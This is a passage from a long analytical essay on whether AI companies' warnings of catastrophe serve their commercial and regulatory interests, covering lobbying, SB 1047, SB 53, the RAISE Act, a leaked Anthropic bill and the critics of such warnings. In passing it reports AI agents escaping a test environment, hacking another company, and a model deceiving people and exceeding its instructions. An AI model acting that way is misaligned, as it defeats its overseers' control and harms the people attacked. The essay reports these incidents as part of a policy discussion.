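The wider accusation is that warnings of extinction drew money into the whole industry. The 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued, for example, that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and so encourages investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) broke this claim into parts and accepted that the money and the warnings arrived together. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion.

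They found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, explains both trends, because it made investors keen to own AI companies and made other people worry about what those companies might build. They also deny that warnings necessarily make AI sound all-powerful, since researchers can warn that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon without claiming that it can do everything.

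The order of events supports Swoboda and colleagues. Microsoft announced its investment in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause and four months before the one-sentence warning about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the coauthors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the dates. However, finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there was none, and Swoboda and colleagues did not ask investors why they had invested.

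ChatGPT also explains the size of the boom better than it explains how the boom began. OpenAI's first donors gave years before ChatGPT existed, some of them out of fear. Anthropic's early money included a round led by Jaan Tallinn and an investment by FTX, made when effective altruists strongly influenced how Sam Bankman-Fried used his money. Even if fear motivated both investments entirely, they would make up less than half of one percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count. But a young company depends on its first backers far more than that percentage implies. Fear may have helped to create two of the leading labs, and customers and products then attracted nearly all the later money.

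Fundraising by two newer companies suggests that even a lab without a product no longer needs an alarming pitch. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 with safety in its name. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised $2 billion in July 2025 with a pitch about making AI more useful and easier to customize. Neither had released a product at the time. Investors seem to have backed both mainly for the founders' records at OpenAI, but the rounds came at different stages of the boom, and two companies are too few to isolate the effect of a safety pitch.

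## Risk warnings and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth relative to competitors. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture expect such rules to help established labs. They think executives talk about catastrophe so that governments will write rules that these labs can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Outsiders can check this accusation more easily than most claims about motive, because companies send letters to legislators and laws specify who must comply.

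### How regulation can help the companies it restrains

Regulation favors large firms when compliance costs about the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose a safety law makes every AI company spend $5 million a year on tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 50 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual sales, 1 percent for one with $500 million, and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. The largest company may gain far more than $5 million if smaller rivals leave the market.

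A license is a more direct barrier, because nobody may enter the business without one. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, and he gave occupational licensing as one example.

Large companies can also benefit from rules they opposed. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Within a week the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook, which had both lobbied to soften the law, gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year.

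In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how some people can support a rule out of conviction while others support it for profit. His example was the ban on selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons and gave politicians a respectable argument for it. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and the Baptists could be sincere. In 2023 Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI. He described people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

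Yandle's idea explains why a rule passes, but not whether it is good. Sunday drinking may have done harm no matter who profited from the ban. Looking at how a rule works, as well as what it is for, helps identify the bootleggers. In 1977, for instance, Congress tightened pollution rules in a way that led new coal power stations to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned naturally cleaner western coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler explained in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that eastern producers of dirtier coal had joined environmentalists in supporting this approach. A simple limit on emissions would have cleaned the air without protecting the eastern mines.

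### What the labs asked for

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. He also proposed safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits, but said the rules should not hold back small startups or open-source projects. Altman repeated this exemption in a post with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". The exemption would have spared weak competitors only until they became a serious threat to OpenAI.

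Other companies' reactions only partly fit the theory that licensing protects incumbents. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing that month. IBM, which did not train the largest models, opposed a new agency at the same hearing. But Google, which had as much to protect as any other company, told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave most AI oversight to existing regulators.

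OpenAI lobbied for weaker regulation in Europe than Altman supported in his Senate testimony. Time magazine obtained documents from the European Commission and reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk" under the AI Act. That category carries some of the Act's strictest duties, and the draft that the European Parliament approved did not include such systems in it. Eight days after testifying, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

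A person could sincerely hold both positions, wanting strict control of future superintelligence and light rules for the chatbots of 2022. But this combination is also the cheapest for a company that sells chatbots, since the expensive rules apply to products it doesn't have yet.

Altman later stopped supporting advance approval. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government permission to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to the Washington Post. If OpenAI had wanted licenses mainly to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Altman may have changed his mind about licensing, or concluded that the Trump administration would not agree to it.

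### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, tested which rules AI labs would accept in practice. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors.

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to limit penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. Legislators made many of these changes. On August 21 Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this.

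On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He argued that the federal government should set such rules and that SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized what the bill actually did. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

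Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice. Newsom signed the bill in September. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and that OpenAI said it could "live with" the bill after it passed.

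| Company | What its leaders said about catastrophic risk | SB 1047 | SB 53, before it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction warning | Opposed | Asked for other ways to comply |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed it | Gave qualified support after changes | Endorsed |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, head of its AI lab, signed it | Opposed | No public endorsement |
| Meta | Chief AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the danger | Opposed | No public endorsement |
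| xAI | Elon Musk had warned of it for years | Musk supported it | No public endorsement |

If executives warned of extinction to obtain protective laws, their companies should have welcomed SB 1047. Of the four companies whose leaders gave such warnings, xAI and Anthropic did, though Anthropic did so only after asking for weaker enforcement. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta, whose chief scientist thought the danger was imaginary. The companies' commercial interests predict these positions better than their leaders' warnings do, but not perfectly, since Anthropic and xAI supported the bill even though they would also have had to comply with it.

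Federal lobbying records reveal little about companies' motives. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, roughly ten times as much as the other two together, but it was also lobbying on privacy, children's safety and many other issues. The disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not whether it supported them. Letters are therefore more useful, although a company can write a letter supporting a bill while its trade association opposes it.

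### Sacks and Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported on October 14 in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was answering *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote of being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks's post as the escalation of a frustration that had been building for months.

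Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He would have preferred one federal standard. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups would help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also suggested that modest rules now could prevent a harsher reaction later, as had happened with nuclear power. This is a commercial argument for regulation, but it does not rely on keeping out rivals.

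Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The revenue threshold is the better answer because it protects startups that compete with Anthropic as well as those that buy from it. The customer argument doesn't cover competitors, and Anthropic could gain from a rule that stopped startups from training rivals to Claude but didn't hurt those building products with it.

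Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role in the state laws. Wiener had been working on SB 1047 for months before Anthropic gave it even qualified support, and OpenAI, Google and Meta failed to persuade legislators to reject it. Sacks published no letter or memo in which Anthropic discussed shutting out smaller companies. He is also a venture capitalist, and his profession profits from the startups he was defending. His complaint about state laws is stronger, because fifty sets of rules would multiply the fixed costs of compliance, and Clark agreed that one federal standard would be better.

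### The arithmetic of New York's law

Sacks's theory should explain laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million.

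The law's maximum fine is $1 million. The smallest company it covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, would take in that much in about 18 hours. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes.

Besides any fines, companies pay to comply with the law. If complying costs $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, the smallest covered company would spend 1 percent of its revenue and Anthropic less than 0.01 percent. The startup with $10 million in sales would spend nothing, but it would have to spend half its revenue if the law applied to everyone. This fits the entry-barrier theory badly, because RAISE imposes costs only on companies that have already succeeded, while an entry barrier has to impose them on companies trying to enter the market.

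The law could still help Anthropic in less obvious ways. A company approaching $500 million in revenue has to prepare for new obligations just as it becomes a serious competitor, and legislators could lower the threshold later. Companies that already publish safety frameworks would also have less to change than large rivals that don't, which might give them an advantage. But they would gain it by doing what the law is meant to encourage, and by 2026 most leading American labs had published such frameworks.

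The history of the penalties also counts against Sacks's theory. The version of RAISE that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Clark objected that the bill was too broad and that large fines could endanger smaller companies, according to TechCrunch. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower fines before signing the bill that December. An executive who wanted to burden small rivals would have had no reason to object on their behalf, though lower fines also benefited Anthropic.

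Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have been a much more effective barrier, because a company would have needed permission before releasing a powerful model. A new lab that had raised $300 million and spent $25 million a month on staff and computing would use up half its money while an agency took six months to review its first model, before it could sell anything. An established lab could keep selling the model it already had a license for. It would also have lawyers who know the agency and engineers who may have helped design the agency's tests. The delay would hurt the newcomer even if the license were free and the officials were fair.

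That is still not evidence of why Altman proposed licensing. Governments license nuclear reactors and new drugs because an unsafe one can do harm before anyone can sue its maker, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI that might escape human control. Licensing would therefore appeal both to a Baptist, who sincerely fears the harm, and to a bootlegger, who would profit from the rule.

### The accusation from the other side

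Sacks thinks that warnings of catastrophe produce too much regulation. In April 2026 Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch argued that they instead distract politicians from regulating present harms. Experiments found little sign that such warnings distract ordinary readers from present harms, but Kayser-Bril is mainly concerned with legislators.

As a precedent, Kayser-Bril writes that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a plan to move people through tubes in high-speed capsules, in order to stop California's high-speed railway. If that was the aim, it failed at first, since construction of the railway officially began in January 2015. Kayser-Bril also says that government documents from before the boom, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October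 2016, described the fear that superintelligent machines could escape control and even cause extinction. It concluded that the prospect should have little effect on current policy. Officials therefore already knew of the danger in 2016, but they took it more seriously in 2023.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and added duties for the developers of the most powerful models, so it doesn't look like the product of a successful diversion. The later effort to weaken the Act fits Kayser-Bril's account better. But OpenAI had already asked for lighter treatment in 2022, before the extinction warnings, so it evidently didn't need them to make its case.

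Sacks and Kayser-Bril describe different kinds of capture, which should leave different evidence. A company trying to keep out competitors would likely lobby for rules they can't meet, while one protecting its own freedom would likely lobby for weak rules, or for one weak law that replaces several stronger ones. OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 mostly fits the second pattern, apart from Altman's licensing proposal. Anthropic's record was harder to classify until October 2026.

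### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says Politico relied on three people who knew of the effort. Anthropic had not intended the public to see the draft, so it is better evidence of what the company would accept than a speech or an essay.

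The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds mirror California's. Amodei's public estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly would not be enough to block a model under this standard, because it doesn't concern a particular model or date.

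Blocking a model would also be slow, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of releasing it.

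Independent evaluators would check the labs' models, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators and license them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

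The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules if the risks grew.

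The draft fits the kind of regulatory capture in which a company gets several state laws replaced by one federal law that rarely binds it, much better than the kind in which a company shuts out smaller rivals. A company trying to shut out rivals would not have proposed evaluators who certify themselves and compete on price, because they would make compliance cheap for everyone, including newcomers. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern about safety. Hashim's criticism deserves extra weight because it appeared in Transformer, whose main funder relies on money from an investor in Anthropic.

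A less cynical explanation is that, after its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to fear officials who could ban a product without convincing a judge. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was more afraid of rules the government might enforce against it than of a government too weak to enforce rules on anyone. That fear is reasonable and compatible with fearing AI. But it is still self-interested, and the draft would also protect a lab that was truly dangerous. Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. These would add to the labs' obligations, so self-protection doesn't explain every part of the draft.

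Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company drafted its published policy ideas as a bill because congressional staff wanted to see how they would look in legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's proposals for slowing AI were too new. Mowshowitz answers that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would settle for. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

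In November, Amodei published a fuller list of principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the danger depends on how developers behave, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that few people outside Anthropic welcomed the proposals. A new draft bill would show whether Anthropic now accepts a regulator that can require developers to hold back a model without first winning in court.

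### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Anthropic's public position had been much bolder than its draft. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had already been accused of hype and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favorably that day.

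Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the executives illegally agreed to compete less, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

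The plaintiffs' lawyer agrees that AI is dangerous and said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs would accept a company deciding by itself to slow down. They object only to a collective decision, which they trace to a July statement by senior employees of several labs, who described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

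If the danger is real, AI labs might need an agreement to stop, since competition may keep each one going even if all would prefer to stop. But manufacturers who fix prices could make the same argument, since each would lose customers by raising prices alone. Antitrust law forbids their agreement because the public pays the higher prices. An agreement among AI labs might benefit the public if slower progress prevented a catastrophe, but judges have little experience weighing an uncertain disaster against a loss in the quality of AI services.

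Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government to restrict competition. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, partly through groups that appeared to be independent. The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even if the railroads' purpose was to destroy their competitors. The ruling helps explain why the plaintiffs say they don't object to the labs asking Congress for rules or for an exemption.

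Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The plaintiffs can quote that reply as a sign of willingness to coordinate, but they have to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. Three executives publicly praising a rival's essay does not necessarily mean that they agreed to anything with its author.

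A slowdown would have affected the companies differently. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leader gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places, but companies that are behind, as Musk's was when he agreed, can catch up if the leader slows more than they do. Every company could find some commercial reason to support a vague proposal for restraint, so their support reveals little until someone specifies who has to slow down and by how much.

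### A limit without a number

OpenAI's proposal of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, came a little closer to that. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and could raise them as safety methods improved. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their pledge that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

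They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Who would gain depends on where the labs set the limit. Suppose, with invented scores on the same text, that the leading lab's model scores 5, the second lab's 6 and a newcomer's 8. A limit of 6 would stop the leader from going further and let the newcomer catch up, which is the opposite of an entry barrier. A limit of 4 would stop nobody for now, so every lab could claim to support it without changing what it was doing.

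Altman and Brockman tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say exactly where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI had already temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. Constantin quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the proposal, although OpenAI also had legal and practical reasons to stop after the agent escaped.

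The requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate resembles the license that Altman requested in 2023 but had turned against by 2025. If the established labs judged the proof, they could delay a new competitor that reached the limit, and the entry-barrier theory would fit the plan well. Having a public agency judge it would remove that conflict of interest, but a newcomer might still run short of money while waiting for a decision.

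## Commercial interests in dismissing catastrophic risk

If governments enforced limits on AI like those OpenAI proposed in November, others besides the labs would lose out. Investors would wait longer for returns, chipmakers would sell fewer chips, and developers that give their models away might have to stop. All of them gain if the public believes that no limit is necessary, and some of their best-known representatives say so, often while accusing people who warn of danger of being motivated by money.

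### How belief in the danger would cost money

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and usually have about ten years to sell them, so a rule that delays a product for two years hurts a fund even if the product eventually succeeds. Open-weight developers let anyone download their models and cannot recall the copies, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If governments required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model, open release would have to end.

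Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, so its sales depend on how much data center capacity its customers build. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang estimated that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and buildings. That leaves at least $33 billion for computing, networking and storage equipment, much of which Nvidia sells. If a slowdown led customers to cancel one such project, its suppliers could lose that much in sales.

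Government officials who own shares in technology companies stand to lose as other investors do, but they can also influence the rules.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on June 6, 2023, a week after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence warning about extinction. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that people who fear extinction never say what evidence would prove them wrong.

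Andreessen ends the essay by asking that startups be allowed to build AI as fast as they can and that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers. Both would help his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI was central to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. Three months before the essay, a16z led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Six months after it, a16z led a large investment in Mistral, which gives away some of its models.

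Andreessen wrote that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly, though he also wrote that questioning people's motives is not enough. By that standard, readers should also discount Andreessen's reassurances about AI, because his firm profits when AI startups grow.

Marc Andreessen's optimism about automation predates the current AI boom, which is some evidence that the boom did not cause it. In 2014 he published an essay denying that robots would take all the jobs, using much the same economics as his 2023 essay on AI. But he was already a venture capitalist in 2014, and he has long stood to gain from new technology. In January 2026 his firm promoted the 2023 essay again by re-releasing a podcast from that year, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). This shows consistency, but his interests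 had not changed either, so it doesn't show whether he would keep the view if it conflicted with them.

His firm's investments also complicate the accusation. Andreessen Horowitz was among the first backers of Safe Superintelligence, a company named for its concern about the danger, and led the $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab. If fear of AI attracts money to safety-minded labs, the firm gains from that too. Regulation that slows everyone down would hurt nearly all its AI investments, so its financial interest is in opposing such rules more than in denying the danger.

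Later events have weakened Andreessen's argument, whatever his reasons for making it. A program can pursue something its makers don't want without being alive. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI shelved a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they show that owning an AI system does not guarantee control of it.

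### LeCun before and after Meta

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligent machines need not have it. Meta then had no powerful language model to give away, and no government was close to restricting one, so the company had little to gain from the article.

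By October 2023 Meta had much more at stake. It had released Llama 2 that July, and governments were discussing licenses for advanced models. LeCun told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. He also accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would kill open AI research. A year later he told the Wall Street Journal that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S."

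LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 but did not change his position on AI risk, and Scott Alexander still counted him among the unworried in 2026. This is some evidence that he had not just been repeating his employer's line, though it would be stronger if he had not acquired a new commercial interest. His startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. It promises systems that are controllable and safe. Its investors gain if people believe that today's language models are a dead end, and LeCun's main reason for dismissing the danger is that these models are too limited to be very dangerous.

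His time at Meta offers better evidence of his sincerity. In 2024, while the company was spending billions of dollars on language models, he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on them. He evidently believed that language models were limited, since this advice did not help Meta recruit researchers or impress investors.

Meta's position changed more than LeCun's. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, soon after setting up a lab to pursue superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source. If Meta planned to keep its best models to itself, it no longer needed to insist that releasing them was safe. Zuckerberg could also have become more cautious because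 the models were becoming more capable, and his public statements don't show which reason mattered more.

### Huang on "doomers"

Huang has criticized the warnings repeatedly in 2026. In January he complained that pessimistic messages were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In March he told Stratechery that he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" into Washington, and that their warnings sometimes helped them raise money or secure regulatory capture. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that by spring he was calling talk of an existential threat "ridiculous" and blaming chief executives with a "God complex".

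Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made his most definite statement in September, when he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei irresponsible and said they must have "ulterior reasons", though he did not know what they were. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) gives the fullest account. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also wanted governments that month to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI.

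Chip exports give Huang another reason to play down the danger. In the March interview, he said that getting American technology into China was probably the most important strategic issue for the American technology industry. A government that thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has more reason to restrict who can buy the chips.

Huang's statements are not perfectly consistent. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before the CBS interview, Huang had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control, and had not adopted President Trump's word "hoax" for fears about AI. Dina thought his new advice to go as fast as possible showed that his position had hardened. But Dina wrote before CBS had broadcast the whole interview, in which Huang added that companies should go "not faster than we should"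 and must not compromise safety. His position changed less than the excerpt suggested. The advice to pause also went slightly against his commercial interest, because a lab that pauses may need fewer chips.

Nvidia can also make money from fear of AI. On September 28 it introduced software to keep AI agents within their authority, which one of its executives said could have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. Part of the system runs on Nvidia's processors, and Hong notes that demand for protection against rogue agents would also sell chips. Huang therefore rejects the danger that might persuade governments to slow AI down, but accepts one that customers can buy a product to prevent. This position suits Nvidia, but an engineer who sincerely thought that AI could become safer as it improved, as cars did, would say the same.

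The forecast will be hard to test. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in ten years also implies that the world will probably survive past 2030, so its survival would do little to show which forecast was right.

### Sacks and his investments

David Sacks is a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump. In August 2025, while he was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, he said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" because AI had not run out of control (Fortune, 2025). Few of the people he was criticizing had expected a catastrophe by then. In September 2026 he said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

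Sacks said he had sold his AI investments before joining the government, but The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments that he had kept, a figure that SFist (2025) repeats. The accounts differ partly because many of these companies appear in his disclosures as hardware or software businesses but market themselves as AI companies. The count is also a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, since one $10 million stake would create a stronger incentive than 449 stakes of $1,000 each.

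US law normally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but the White House gave Sacks waivers. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Public's Radio that these were "sham ethics waivers" intended to let him profit from his position. *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) describes a report that Trump officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking AI regulation. This is evidence that some officials were suspicious of him, but it doesn't show what Sacks believes. Many investors without a government job share his views, so he could well have held them anyway. The conflict of interest would still matter, because officials are supposed to avoid profiting even from decisions they sincerely think are right.

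There is little evidence of what Andreessen, LeCun, Huang and Sacks say privately about catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's lawsuit made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another, but no case has produced a similar record for these four men. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers that was more worrying than the company's public statements. That precedent makes Hinton's charge of hidden fears about AI more plausible, but it doesn't confirm it.

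### What large companies leave out

Most large companies neither warn of AI catastrophe nor dismiss it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by stock market value, and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected the documents mostly in early 2026 and included an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results.

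Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. For this estimate, they counted each company randomly chosen from the other 900 nine times, because it represented nine companies. The table compares some of the risks with the judgments of 272 experts in an earlier survey.

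| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest | Among the five that experts rated most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment, or AI acting against human goals | 2% | 0.2% | No |
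| Competitive racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% | Yes |

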